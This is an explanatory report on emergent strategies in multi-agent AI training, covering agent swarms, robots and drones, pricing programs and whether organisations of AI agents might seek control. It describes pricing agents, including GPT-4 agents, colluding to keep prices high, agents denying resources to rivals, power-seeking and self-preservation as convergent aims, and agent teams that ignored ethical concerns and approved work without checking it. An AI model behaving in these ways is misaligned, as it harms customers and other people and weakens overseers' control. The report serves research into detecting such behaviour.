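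Moonshot's reward for the lead agent had three parts. The first rewarded creating helpers, because early in training the lead agent tended to do everything itself and so never found out whether delegation worked. The agent could exploit this by creating many helpers without dividing the task sensibly, so the second part rewarded subtasks that helpers completed. The third measured the quality of the finished task. Moonshot reduced the weights on the first two parts, λ₁ and λ₂, to zero over the course of training, so that only the quality of the result counted at the end.

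For each task, the program collected several attempts and compared each one's reward with the average. It then made the words in better-than-average attempts more likely, and skipped any word whose probability had already moved too far in either direction.

Moonshot also limited how long a task could take, measured in critical steps. The critical steps in each stage are the lead agent's steps plus those of its slowest helper. If three helpers work side by side for 10, 12 and 30 steps and the lead agent takes one step to launch them, the stage takes 31 critical steps, compared with 52 for a single agent doing the same work in sequence. Splitting the longest job into two halves of 15 steps reduces the total to 16. Adding a helper without shortening the longest job does not reduce the number of critical steps.

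| Test | One agent | Swarm |
|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp (facts that are hard to find on the web) | 60.6 | 78.4 |
| WideSearch (collecting many items of information) | 72.7 | 79.0 |
| Moonshot's own test of large tasks | 41.6 | 58.3 |

The swarm also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster. On BrowseComp, it led a single agent by 17.8 points, but the lead shrank to 3.5 when the single agent could discard its accumulated history on running out of room, which raised that agent's score to 74.9. Much of the swarm's advantage may come from giving each helper a fresh memory.

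The limit on critical steps also let the swarm do more total work than one agent. Moonshot's Kimi website lists a maximum of 100 helpers and 1,500 tool calls per task, and Kimi's *Agent Swarm Capabilities* raises these figures to 300 helpers and 4,000 steps for K2.6. These comparisons are between the swarm and single agents, so they don't show how much better the trained lead agent is than one only prompted to delegate.

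By the standard applied to OpenAI Five, delegation in Kimi counts as rewarded, because the agent at first earned points for each helper. Training tasks and a time limit that favoured parallel work added to the incentive. The agent still delegated after the points were phased out, which shows that delegation had become useful under those conditions. Moonshot says the lead agent's mixture of specialists emerges "organically", and no reward named particular roles. But people have written a great deal about dividing a project among researchers, fact-checkers and editors, so the roles could easily have been demonstrated in its training text.

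*Small Model as Master Orchestrator* (2026) rewards parallel work even more directly. The lead model's reward is the sum of four scores, for a correct answer, the right output format, diversity and efficiency. Half of the diversity score depends on how many calls the model makes at once.

Academic researchers have also trained whole teams. Zhang's collection includes 42 reinforcement-learning methods. Ten entries reward all agents for a shared result and 15 mix several kinds of reward, but only one estimates what a single message contributed to the outcome. None trains a lead agent to decide when to stop. Zhang chose the entries by hand, so the counts describe only that collection.

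### Feedback in words

A team can also improve without changes to its networks. *LangMARL* (Yao, Da and colleagues, 2026) treats each agent's written instructions as its policy and rewrites them after play. The result is therefore a prompted team, although the procedure copies centralised training with decentralised execution.

Each agent receives a text description of what it can observe, and the reward is the team's result. In one game, Overcooked, two cooks prepare and deliver soup in a cramped kitchen. After each round, a language model acting as the critic reads the whole record and writes a separate assessment for each agent, explaining which of its actions helped or hurt. A second model turns each assessment into a suggested change, a third merges the suggestions from several rounds, and a fourth rewrites the agent's instructions. During play, each agent sees only its own observations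 and instructions.

The next table compares results after five rounds of improvement with results from fixed prompts and from the best rival method for improving prompts. In Pistonball, a row of pistons must work together to move a ball, and each piston sees only its own part of the scene.

| Task | Fixed prompts | Best rival method | LangMARL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overcooked, Forced Coordination | 73.3 | 138.5 | 148.9 |
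| Overcooked, Coordination Ring | 140.0 | 163.8 | 184.4 |
| Overcooked, Counter Circuit | 40.0 | 68.7 | 77.8 |
| Pistonball, 10 agents | −0.9 | 33.5 | 37.2 |
| Pistonball, 20 agents | −11.5 | 14.3 | 22.9 |
| Mathematics problems | 23.2 | 53.8 | 56.0 |

Most of the improvement comes from feedback of any kind. Giving each agent separate feedback adds less, about 9 to 21 points in the five Overcooked kitchens. A soup normally earns 20 points, so the gain is roughly half a soup to one soup per game. It is still consistent with the credit assignment problem, since neither cook can learn what to change from a general comment that the team was too slow.

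The results provide less evidence about whether agents discover specialised roles. The layout of an Overcooked kitchen can determine much of the division of labour, for instance by putting the ingredients within reach of only one cook. The critic is also a language model, so its advice on teamwork draws on human writing. Because the policies are written, researchers can read them after every round and see when an instruction such as "leave the onions to your partner" first appears.

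### Copies that cannot talk

In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?*, Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested what copies of a model can do together without team training or messages. They gave thirteen models single-round games and told each copy that the other players were running the same model. Scores ranged from −1 for the worst possible joint result to 1 for the best, with 0 matching the worst symmetric Nash equilibrium (one in which every player uses the same strategy).

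In the example of the two guards with the door and the box, the equilibrium with identical strategies gives the average of 1/3 worked out earlier, which scores 0. If both copies reason in the same way and stay at the door, their average result is 0. That is a quarter of the way from 1/3 down to the worst result of −1, so they score −0.25. If both go for the box, they score −1.

In two-player games, Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Luna almost always beat the equilibrium, and Gemini reached the best joint result in five of seven kinds of game. Smaller models did fairly well when both players had to choose the same action, but several scored below −0.5 when the players had to choose different actions. Two copies of one network tend to choose the same action, which helps when they need to match but hurts when they need to act differently, such as when one must hold a door while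 the other fetches a box.

Coordination declined in games with four to six agents divided into two teams. With two actions, eight of the eleven models scored below the equilibrium in three of the six kinds of game. With three actions, nearly every model scored below it in nearly every kind. The best model, Gemma 4 e4B, scored between 0 and 0.49 with two actions and between −0.12 and 0.24 with three.

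Sinishaw and colleagues left the two strongest models out of the team games because of the cost. Their result for larger groups therefore covers only models with 1 to 14 billion parameters and can't safely be extended to the leading systems. They also tested prompted copies, so the result shows only what a team lacks before training.

### Is a team worth its cost?

A team usually makes more calls to the model than a single agent does, and the extra computing could explain its better results. In *Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent*, Dylan, Brennan and colleagues (2026) gave a team and a single agent the same number of calls for improving their prompts. The team had a planner, an executor that takes the actions and a critic that steps in when progress stalls, all copies of one frozen model with 7 billion parameters.

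On 134 household tasks in a text-based simulation, the team succeeded in 76.9 per cent and the single agent in 75.4 per cent, a difference of two tasks that could easily be chance (p = 0.80). The team also made 1.8 times as many calls per task in the final test, because the two were held to equal usage only while the prompts were being improved. On a simulated shopping site the team scored lower, 0.185 against 0.245, although this difference could also be chance.

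The prompt search ended with empty prompts for the planner and the critic. Both kept running with default instructions and intervened hundreds of times, but the critic never changed what the executor did. Improving the executor's prompt alone raised the single agent's success rate by 9.7 percentage points.

This result is compatible with Moonshot's. Household tasks proceed one action at a time, so three agents have nothing to do in parallel, whereas a search across a hundred sources divides easily. Moonshot also changed the lead agent's weights, while Dylan and colleagues changed only the prompts of a small model. However, Moonshot's figures lack the comparison that Dylan and colleagues made with a single agent using the same computing power.

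### Denying others tools, data or computing power

None of the experiments above shows jointly trained language-model agents taking tools, computing power, data or market access from others, and most gave the agents no chance to. Kimi's helpers work for one lead agent with no rival, and the cooks in Overcooked share a reward. In noughts and crosses, every mark takes a square from the opponent, but the rules require that, and the advice to block a line of two appears in many texts.

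Two results described earlier come closer. The language models that Piche and colleagues trained together became greedy, but taking a larger share is quite different from disabling a rival. In the apple-gathering game, a model wrote the program with rules for chasing and shooting, but it worked from prompts and feedback and was not trained against other agents.

Researchers could test whether agents learn to deny resources to rivals, using a design modelled on hide-and-seek. Two teams of agents would work on separate tasks and share a limited pool of database connections, which any agent could reserve. Each team's reward would be its own finished work minus the other team's, with no reward for reserving connections. Researchers would count the connections each team reserved but left unused, before and after joint training. If that count rose only when a rival was present, the agents would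 have learned to deny a resource. The count before training would show how much of the behaviour the models had already learned from human writing.

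## Robots, drones and pricing algorithms

At the end of their paper on Dota 2, Berner and colleagues at OpenAI hypothesized that their methods could solve any continuous zero-sum game between two teams, as long as hundreds of thousands of copies of the game can run in parallel.

The hypothesis implies several conditions. The two sides must want opposite results, and a program must be able to score the result. The simulator must match reality closely enough for a policy to work in both. The rules must stay the same until training is finished. Each trial must also take little computation, because the agents need billions of them.

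OpenAI Five's training used about 770 petaflop/s-days of computing (one petaflop/s-day is the work of a machine that does 10¹⁵ calculations a second for a day). It played 45,000 years of Dota 2 in 180 days of training, or about 250 years a day. Since the games ran at roughly half their normal speed, about 180,000 must have been running at any moment. Changes to the rules would have required more computing. Berner and colleagues roughly estimated that starting again after each of their twenty major changes would have taken 40 months instead of ten.

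Computing power is now much less of an obstacle, at least for simpler games. In *Intercepting an Agile Target with Net-Carrying Drones using Competitive Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Gavin and Bronz (2026) ran 10 billion steps of a drone-chasing game in about five and a half hours on one machine with a single graphics card. Outside video games, an accurate simulator is harder to get than enough computing power. A Dota 2 agent trains and competes in the same software, but a robot has to cope with slipping wheels, delayed signals and noisy sensors that its simulator only approximates.

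### Robots that take each other's blocks

The closest physical counterpart to ramp locking comes from the Chinese company Tencent. In *Cooperative-Competitive Team Play of Real-World Craft Robots*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026) used small wheeled robots that can carry hollow blocks and unfold ramps to reach a second floor. Two teams each try to build a two-storey structure, and the team that finishes its structure wins. The arena has one block too few for both to finish.

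The robots learned to exploit the shortage. In one game, a robot drove into the other team's area and raised a block there, which stopped the opponents from finishing. In another, a robot took a block from the opponents' structure and used it to complete its own team's building. The reward covered only the finished building, so the robots discovered both strategies. However, hand-written rules had narrowed their choices by excluding impossible actions and some that the researchers judged unhelpful. Zhao and colleagues' examples of these rules concern handling objects, such as backing into a ramp, so the rules probably did not steer the robots towards stealing.

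The physical robots also blocked their opponents, but Zhao and colleagues do not report how often this worked. They compared two simulators, a fast one used for training and a slower one that behaves more like the robots. One team or the other finished its building in 73 per cent of games in the fast simulator and 43 per cent in the slower one. The researchers attribute the drop to timing. In training, all the robots complete each action at the same moment, but a real robot takes longer to turn than to keep driving, so a plan that needs two robots to move in step can fail.

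To fix this, they recorded situations from the realistic simulator and started new training games from them. They also made actions fail at random during training. Together, these changes raised the number of finished games in the realistic simulator from 13 to 20 (67 per cent), though each figure comes from only 30 games.

### Football with four-legged robots

Su, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Real-World Cooperative and Competitive Soccer with Quadrupedal Robot Teams*, trained two attackers to play against one defender. Separate networks learned to walk, dribble and kick, and a higher-level network chose each robot's skill and direction five times a second. Attackers and defenders took turns training against stored versions of each other.

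In simulation, the attackers learned to pass. Later, one of them would wait with the ball to draw the defender in while its teammate moved ahead to receive a pass. In the most elaborate play, one attacker blocked the defender so that the other could get by and pass the ball forward.

Su and colleagues did not explicitly reward coordination, but some of their rewards encouraged it. The attacking robots discovered how to shield the ball, but the rewards already penalised them whenever an opponent was near it. Only the attacker closest to the ball earned points for approaching it, which encouraged the two attackers to take different roles.

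The researchers then ran the policies on real robots without further training. Two attackers passed and scored against a defender scripted to chase the ball, and in another game a robot passed to a human teammate, who scored. Su and colleagues give these as examples and report no win rates for the real robots. In simulation, the attackers won 89 per cent of games against the scripted defender from starting positions like those in training, but 69 per cent when the researchers placed them in a larger area.

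### Drones that hunt together

In Gavin and Bronz's simulation, three drones with nets chase a fourth, and all three receive a reward when any of them catches it. The pursuers learned to take turns, with one rushing in while the others stayed back for a second attempt. They also spread out and pushed the evader towards the edge of its zone to cut off its escape.

This control strategy depends on a rule that only the evader loses points for approaching the edge of a small zone in the middle of the arena. A real intruder could fly away. The pursuers rarely surrounded the evader, perhaps because the small zone made that unnecessary. They caught the strongest evader in 88 per cent of games, compared with 20 per cent for the best hand-designed method. The comparison favours the trained pursuers, though, because they and that evader had trained against each other.

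In *Decentralized End-to-End Multi-AAV Pursuit*, Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained two pursuers that closed in on a third drone from different sides in real outdoor flights. The researchers rewarded this pincer movement almost directly, with points for keeping a set distance apart and for approaching from different angles. It is still a joint strategy, because in simulations without obstacles a lone pursuer never caught an evader faster than itself, while a pair always did.

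The outdoor test kept some of the simulator's simplifications. Li and colleagues added an imaginary circular wall to the drones' sensor data, and the pursuers got the evader's position from shared tracking estimates instead of detecting it themselves. The published flight shows that the manoeuvre can work on real drones, but not how often it does.

Other drone experiments had one drone on each side, so they did not test teamwork. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *AgilePE*, mention "cooperative flanking" in their abstract, but they tested one pursuer against one evader. The evader learned to dash behind the pursuer and stay out of its view, including in tests with real drones. In *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a real drone chased a simulated evader.

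Rewarding only the result may help policies transfer from simulation to hardware. Pasumarti, Bianchi and Loquercio (2025), in *Agile Flight Emerges from Multi-Agent Competitive Racing*, trained two racing drones mainly with points for passing gates and a bonus for finishing a lap first. The drones learned to overtake and block without a reward for either. These policies worked more reliably on real drones than policies trained in the same simulator without an opponent and with a reward for progress along the course, possibly because an opponent forces a drone off the ideal line and so prepares it for more situations.

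### Air combat

Learned air combat programs have been tested on full-size aircraft, but only with one aircraft on each side. In August 2020, the US defence research agency DARPA staged a contest in which a program from the company Heron Systems beat an experienced F-16 pilot in all five simulated dogfights. The program had exact information about its opponent's position, which a pilot in the air does not have.

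In 2023, programs of this kind flew the X-62A, a modified F-16 with safety pilots on board, against a crewed F-16. According to DARPA, the team made more than 100,000 lines of changes to flight-critical software over 21 test flights, which gives some idea of the work needed to move such programs from simulation to a real aircraft.

Teamwork could not appear in these duels. Two later papers, *Coordinated Strategies in Realistic Air Combat by Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025) and *Enhancing Aerial Combat Tactics through Hierarchical Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2025), train several simulated aircraft together, with layered controllers, as the football robots have. This work is not evidence of how real aircraft would fight together.

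### Pricing programs that learn to avoid price wars

Pricing programs used by competing shops can learn a joint strategy even without a team reward. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion*, Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) put two such programs in a simulated market. Each sold one product, chose among 15 prices and learned only from its own profit. The programs could not exchange messages.

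They used Q-learning, a simple method that keeps a table of estimated long-run profits for every price in every situation. Here a situation was the pair of prices from the previous period, so each table had 15 × 15 × 15 = 3,375 entries. After each period, a program updated one entry:

Q(s, p) ← (1 − α)Q(s, p) + α[π + δ max Q(s′, p′)]

In this formula, p is the price chosen in situation s, π is the resulting profit and s′ is the new situation. The maximum is over the next price, p′. The constant α sets the speed of learning, and δ, which was 0.95, sets the weight of future profit. A program usually chose the price with the highest entry. It also tried random prices, but less and less often.

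A version with two prices and invented profits shows how this can keep prices high.

| Own profit | Rival's price is high | Rival's price is low |
|---|---|---|
| Own price is high | 10 | 3 |
| Own price is low | 13 | 6 |

In a single period, a low price earns more whatever the rival does, so ordinary competition leaves each seller with 6. Repeated play can change this in four steps:

1. At first both programs choose mostly at random. What a rival does next has little connection with a price cut, so the table mainly reflects the immediate gain from cutting.
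2. As random choices become rarer, each program responds more predictably, and the other's table begins to reflect those responses.
3. At some point, both programs may happen to charge low prices for one period after a cut and then return to high ones. A cut now earns 13 + 0.95 × 6 = 18.7 over two periods, while keeping the price high earns 10 + 0.95 × 10 = 19.5. The tables come to favour the high price.
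4. This pattern tends to last because neither program gains by changing it. Patterns that leave cuts unpunished tend to break down, because the programs learn that cutting pays.

In the full experiment, the programs typically earned profits 70 to 90 per cent of the way from the competitive level to the monopoly level. Calvano and colleagues then forced one program to cut its price for a single period. The other cut its price in response, and both returned to high prices over the next few periods. This punishment made the original cut unprofitable.

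High prices are a joint control strategy here because each seller limits what the other can gain by undercutting, and the strategy fails if either stops. The pricing programs learned it without any reward for cooperation. The sellers are in a general-sum game in which both gain at their customers' expense.

### Evidence from petrol stations and language models

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software became widely available to petrol stations in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2020) inferred which stations had adopted it from sudden changes in behaviour, such as more frequent price changes and faster reactions to rivals. Adoption raised average profit margins by about 9 per cent, but only at stations with local competitors. In markets with two stations, margins did not change when only one adopted the software,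 but rose by 28 per cent when both did.

The rise began about a year after both stations had adopted the software, as one would expect if the programs took time to learn not to undercut each other. However, the researchers observed prices and margins, not the software. An update from a common supplier could also have raised margins after a delay.

Language models can reach high prices without this long learning period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, told agents running on GPT-4 to maximise long-run profit in a simulated market. Within a few hundred rounds, the agents settled on prices above the competitive level, by an amount that depended on small differences in the instructions. *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences* (2025) adapted this design for GPT-4o and labels its two sets of instructions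 "collusive" and "competitive".

It is harder to say that language model agents discovered these prices, since their training data probably includes a great deal about price wars. Sellers may soon use such agents widely. *How language model agents reshape price competition* (2026) cites a published blueprint for building shopping and merchant agents with Anthropic's Claude.

### Objections to the pricing results

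One objection is that Q-learning is too slow to matter in practice. In a typical setting, Calvano and colleagues' programs needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which would take about 590 days if prices changed every minute, or more than 2,300 years if they changed daily. In *Artificial Collusion* (2022), den Boer, Meylahn and Schinkel examined how the algorithm works and found no immediate reason for alarm. *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents* (2026) adds that competitors may be able to exploit such programs, and that language models are of interest partly because they may avoid both problems.

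High prices might also result from poor learning. Abada and Lambin (2023) argue in *Artificial Intelligence: Can Seemingly Collusive Outcomes Be Avoided?* that programs can reach seemingly collusive results because they explore too little. The response to the forced price cut is partial evidence against this explanation, because a program that had merely failed to try low prices would not be expected to punish a rival for using them.

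The objection that the simulated markets are too simple is harder to answer. When Calvano and colleagues raised the number of sellers from two to four, the profit gain in their main example fell from 85 to 56 per cent of the gap between competitive and monopoly profit. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) points out that most studies use identical or nearly identical agents, while real firms differ in their models, instructions and information. Language models remove much of the delay, but experiments with copies of one model in a simulated market do not answer this objection.

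### Which conditions each case met

| Case | Opposed sides | Realistic simulator | Clear score | Stable rules | Cheap trials |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Block-building robots | Yes | In part; many plans failed because of timing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Robot football | Yes | Good enough for passes and goals; no win rates on real robots | Yes, plus smaller rewards | Yes | Yes |
| Drone pursuit | Yes | Good enough for demonstrations with simplified sensing | Yes | Yes, within an artificial boundary | Yes |
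| Air combat | Yes | Good enough for test flights, after extensive software changes | Yes, in exercises | Yes, in exercises | Yes, in simulation |
| Pricing programs | No | A simple model of customers | Yes, profit | Only in simulation | Only in simulation |

The robots and drones met most of the conditions, and their main difficulty was the simulator. Pricing programs learned a joint strategy without meeting the zero-sum condition, so such strategies can emerge without it. OpenAI's hypothesis was about which games its methods could solve. A pricing program that learns in a live market has a different difficulty, because its owner loses money on every bad trial while costs, customers and competitors keep changing.

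## Do the results support fears about organisations made of AI agents?

Two pricing programs kept prices high although each learned only from its own profit. Some researchers fear a larger version of this, in which an organisation of AI agents gains control over money, computing power or access that people need, without any agent intending it. The strategies that game-playing agents learned appear to support this fear. The argument is as follows, though each researcher discussed below holds only parts of it.

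1. Optimising a group's result finds means that nobody specified.
2. Those means often include control over things that others need.
3. This happens even though no member receives a reward for control.
4. People will optimise organisations of AI agents in a similar way.
5. Such organisations may therefore seek control even though none of their members does.

The conclusion is only that this may happen, so one convincing case would be enough to show that it is possible. Showing that it is likely in a real organisation takes more evidence.

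### Why control helps with many goals

Instrumental convergence is the idea that some things, such as resources and survival, help with almost any goal, so agents with very different goals will tend to pursue them. For example, an agent that only wanted to calculate digits of π would still have a reason to acquire resources. Stephen Omohundro wrote about the idea in 2008, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom gave a widely used statement of it in 2012. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on governing systems of many agents, lists self-preservation, keeping one's present goals, better thinking, better technology and more resources as things such agents would pursue.

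Alexander Turner and colleagues turned part of this idea into mathematics in 2021. Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, explains their result and criticises it. They define an agent's power in a situation s as

Power(s) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here R(s) is the reward for being in s, V*(s) is the highest total reward the agent can collect from s, and γ is the discount factor. E is the average over all the reward functions the agent might have. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for being in s, and the fraction keeps the result finite when γ is close to 1.

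Suppose an agent can either switch itself off for good or enter a building, choose one of three rooms and stay there. Each of these four outcomes has a reward drawn at random between 0 and 1. The power of being off is 0.5, the average of one draw. The power at the building's entrance is 0.75, the average of the best of three draws. Four different rewards can be assigned to the outcomes in 24 ways, and one of the rooms has the highest reward in 18 of them, so a far-sighted agent will usually prefer the building.

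Turner and colleagues prove a general version, in which agents tend to go where they keep more options open. This theorem is about an agent keeping its own options, whereas the earlier inequality for zero-sum games was about taking options from an opponent. Turner and colleagues also conjecture that far-sighted agents will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents.

Thorstad objects that something can be useful to an agent without the agent pursuing it. Money would help Thorstad with many goals, but Thorstad would not rob a bank to get it, because other people's welfare and the rule of law matter too. The most serious fears are that agents will disempower humanity, but an agent might also pursue some power without pursuing nearly enough to do that.

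Thorstad also doubts that counting possible rewards reveals much about real agents. Suppose we replace the "off" state with Dreamland, Thorstad's name for ten harmless places that the agent can move between but never leave. The best of the 13 places is then in Dreamland 10 times out of 13, so the same reasoning implies that most agents would choose to go there and stay. Anyone who replies that a sensible agent would treat the ten places as much the same is no longer using counting to infer what agents want.

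Tarsney (2025) concludes in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* that there is some truth in calling power a convergent goal. But the claim may have little predictive use, because an agent's options cannot always be ranked by how much power they give.

Unlike the counting argument, the games have a specific reward and a record of training. The hiders learned to lock ramps because it was useful, and reinforcement learning makes actions that raise the score more likely. But they had no scruples that could have stopped them, and their reward did not penalise shutting seekers in a corner.

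Language models differ in this respect. Thorstad asked OpenAI's GPT-4o whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up research if its sole aim were to cure cancer quickly, and it said no on moral grounds. This is weak evidence, because a model's answer to a question does not show how it would act as one agent among many.

### From single agents to groups and processes

Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, apply instrumental convergence to groups. They call a behaviour emergent if a group shows it but its individual members do not, as when termites build a mound that no single termite could. (Elsewhere in this report, "emergent" means that training alone produced a behaviour.) A group might seek power or preserve itself because this helps the group, even if it helps no member. In one of their examples, moderation bots on a social network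 gradually shift users' political views, although each bot only filters posts or tries to keep users engaged.

Hammond and colleagues did not use hide-and-seek as evidence for such fears. They classed its tool use as the behaviour of individual agents under pressure from other agents. They knew of no example of collective agency among advanced AI agents, such as those that run on language models, and called discussion of the subject quite speculative.

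Andrew Critch is concerned with processes more than groups. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (Critch, 2021) describes processes that keep going whichever agents carry out the steps. An everyday example is a group walking to a restaurant. If one person wanders off, the others keep walking and that person catches up. It hardly matters who is in front.

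In Critch's main story, companies automate their management because companies that don't automate fall behind. The automated companies trade more and more with each other, people lose track of what they are doing, and the companies eventually use up resources that people need to survive. Critch also tells versions in which engineering is automated before management, or in which banks automate instead of being bypassed, and they all end the same way. Competitive pressure steers the process by favouring whatever produces faster. Critch declines to call the process an agent and argues that well-behaved agents would not be enough to stop it, because people would also have to reduce the pressure.

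The autocurriculum in hide-and-seek is a small process similar to the one in these stories, though the stories are not evidence that such a process will happen. All six stages appeared whether the agents shared a network or each had its own, so the sequence did not depend on one particular set of agents. The arena did matter, since lone hiders never got past the second stage without walls. This fits Critch's view that changing the conditions can be more effective than changing the agents.

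A third version of the idea is about agents whose goals differ but do not conflict. *The Instrumental Convergence of Crowds*, an online essay, argues that such agents will cooperate on whatever is useful to all of them, and that the larger and more varied the group, the more general those shared aims must be. For example, an agent that books travel and one that writes software have little in common, but both could use more computing time. The essay suggests that a group would find login credentials more attractive than money, because its members can share credentials without dividing them.

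The author also thinks one version of this claim is trivial and another false, with a useful version in between. Agents that disliked the group's drift towards general aims could cooperate to prevent it. The games do not test the idea, because teammates in hide-and-seek and Dota 2 shared a goal.

### Checking the premises

The cases are good evidence for the premise that optimisation finds methods nobody specified. Box surfing, for example, surprised even the people who built the arena. But optimisation doesn't find everything. AlphaStar learned very little in a short training run without human games.

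The premise that these means often include control should be limited to situations where agents' goals conflict. Hiders locked ramps, robots took blocks from the other team and orchard agents kept others off their territory, but in each case the agents wanted something that others also wanted or were trying to prevent. In the apple-gathering game, agents fired at each other less when apples were plentiful. Control may also be less common than these cases suggest, because researchers are more likely to describe a striking strategy than a dull one.

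Agents received no reward for control in hide-and-seek or the block-building robots' game, but OpenAI directly rewarded its Dota 2 heroes for some kinds of denial.

The weakest premise is that people will optimise organisations of AI agents much as they optimise game-playing teams. Most teams of language models do not train together, and in Moonshot's Kimi only the lead agent learned. But reinforcement learning is not the only way to optimise. A company that tries several arrangements of agents and keeps the most profitable one also selects for results, as does a market where less profitable companies close. This kind of selection probably tests far fewer alternatives than self-play does, so it may take much longer to find an unexpected strategy.

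The closest evidence from organisations of language models is in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave the same 12 tasks to a single copy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 and to teams of copies with different roles. Ten tasks asked for business proposals in situations where US federal agencies had penalised real companies, and two asked for software. The teams did better on the business goals but worse on ethics. For the proposals, ethics meant keeping to the principles Anthropic had published for the model. About a fifth of the ethics gap on the proposals came from single agents that refused the task or proposed something else entirely.

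Shen and colleagues found two main causes. When a team split up a task, an agent responsible only for financial projections tended not to consider who might be harmed. When an agent did raise an ethical concern, the others ignored it and left it out of later emails. In the software teams, reviewers often approved work without checking it properly. So the team's result was worse than what the same model tended to produce alone, although no one had told the agents to ignore ethics in these tests.

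This supports the idea that good behaviour in each agent does not guarantee good behaviour in the organisation. It doesn't support the idea that organisations seek control, which the researchers did not measure. The teams also had not trained together. The ethics gap depends on the model, too. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, it shrank from 0.48 to 0.05 on a scale of 0 to 1 for the business proposals, and from 0.15 to 0.01 for a program that decided which patients to treat for sepsis, but it stayed at 0.14 in a news recommendation task. Two OpenAI models showed little consistent gap.

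### Objections to using the games as evidence

Hide-and-seek is nearly zero-sum, so it may not be surprising that hiders learned to take away the seekers' tools. But the orchard agents also learned to shut others out, although the rules did not make them opponents, and the pricing programs learned to limit each other in a way that benefited both. The objection still limits the conclusion to organisations that have rivals or depend on something scarce. These include most businesses, as well as teams within one company that share a computing budget.

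Baker and colleagues reached the last stage of hide-and-seek with separate networks as well as with one network controlling every hider, which arguably isn't a team. In capture the flag, teammates with their own networks and rewards still learned to camp in the enemy base, which depends on a partner, although many of these teammates were closely related. The two pricing programs did not copy each other. Organisations of language-model agents often consist of copies of one model, so they resemble the hiders that shared a network.

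The designers gave the agents a lock, but the hiders also found ways to keep resources from the seekers without it. When agents could not lock ramps, the hiders pulled the ramp indoors, and in the food-protection game they pushed the seekers into a corner with their own bodies. Agents can deny others a resource if they have any way to move it, hold it or stand in front of it. Office software offers many ways to do this, such as reserving a server or changing who can open a file.

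The lock shows how much agents' strategies depend on the design of their tools. Seekers could never undo a hider's lock. If they could have, locking the ramps would probably have been worth much less. An organisation can likewise limit agents' ability to block each other's access to resources, by making reservations expire and letting a person override permissions.

Another difference is that hide-and-seek resets after each round, so no hider held a ramp beyond the end of a round. With a discount horizon of about 500 steps, hiders could plan for the whole round, but they had no reason to keep anything after it ended. The game is therefore no evidence that agents will build up lasting control.

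The pricing programs are better evidence for fears about organisations made of AI agents than the hide-and-seek agents are, because the programs' market never reset and their high prices lasted. An organisation whose agents keep accounts, files and contracts from one task to the next is more like that market than like the hide-and-seek arena.

The most damaging objection concerns the words "though no member does". Every hider received the team's score, so each gained as much from a locked ramp as the team did. Whether the team or its members sought to deny seekers the ramps is then only a matter of description. This objection is right for hide-and-seek. A hider with no teammates also learned to lock ramps, so the strategy does not need a team. The results support only the more modest finding that agents learned to deny tools to opponents without a reward for doing so.

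A group can, however, pursue a goal that none of its parts pursues. Jørgensen, Weichwald and Hammond (2026) give an example in *Causal Foundations of Collective Agency*, using a common training method that pairs a policy with a critic. In their simple model, the critic aims only to predict rewards accurately and the policy aims only to get high scores from the critic, but they prove that the pair acts like a single agent that maximises the reward.

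Researchers have proposed a general test, under which a group counts as an agent if treating it as one, with a goal of its own, correctly predicts what it does, including after someone changes its circumstances. They tried this on five simulated countries, whose 1,000 citizens voted on how much pollution to allow. They changed the citizens' preferences and predicted the new results by treating each country as one agent. When each country adopted the median vote, the prediction error was 89 per cent lower than if they had assumed that nothing would change. When a randomly chosen citizen decided for each country, it was 9 per cent higher. The population was the same in both cases, so whether a country acted like one agent depended on how it made decisions.

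### What to look for in a real organisation

The test suggests a way to study organisations of AI agents without determining what each member wants. *Human Values Matter* (2026), a study of communities of language-model agents, defines power-seeking as action aimed mainly at gaining control, influence or resources beyond what an agent needs for short-term survival, and self-preservation as action aimed mainly at avoiding an immediate loss. An observer cannot see aims directly, but can check how much an organisation holds, how much it uses and what makes the gap between them grow.

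| What to examine | Evidence that the organisation seeks control | Evidence against |
|---|---|---|
| Servers, accounts and permissions it holds | It holds more and more that it does not use | Its holdings rise and fall with its workload |
| Rivals | It holds more when others need the same resource | It holds as much when nobody else needs it |
| History | The surplus appeared after people began selecting for results | The surplus was there from the start, or the instructions asked for it |
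| Individual agents | The surplus remains when people replace any one agent | It disappears when people replace a particular agent |
| A single agent with the same goal and budget | The single agent builds up no surplus | The single agent builds up just as much |

No row is enough on its own. A careful organisation may keep spare servers for busy days, and it would still keep them after a change of staff. A surplus that changes with other people's needs instead of the organisation's own is a more telling sign. The comparison with a single agent tests whether the organisation itself matters. If a lone agent hoards just as much, as the lone hider also locked ramps, the behaviour may still be dangerous, but the cause is the goal or the incentives.

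Researchers could also check by changing the incentives. If they made a hoarded resource useless to rivals, an organisation that held it to keep them out should release it, while one that held it from habit would not. Researchers can run this experiment easily in a simulation. In a real company they would usually have to wait for a natural change, such as a competitor closing or a new supplier ending a shortage, and compare what the agents held before and after.
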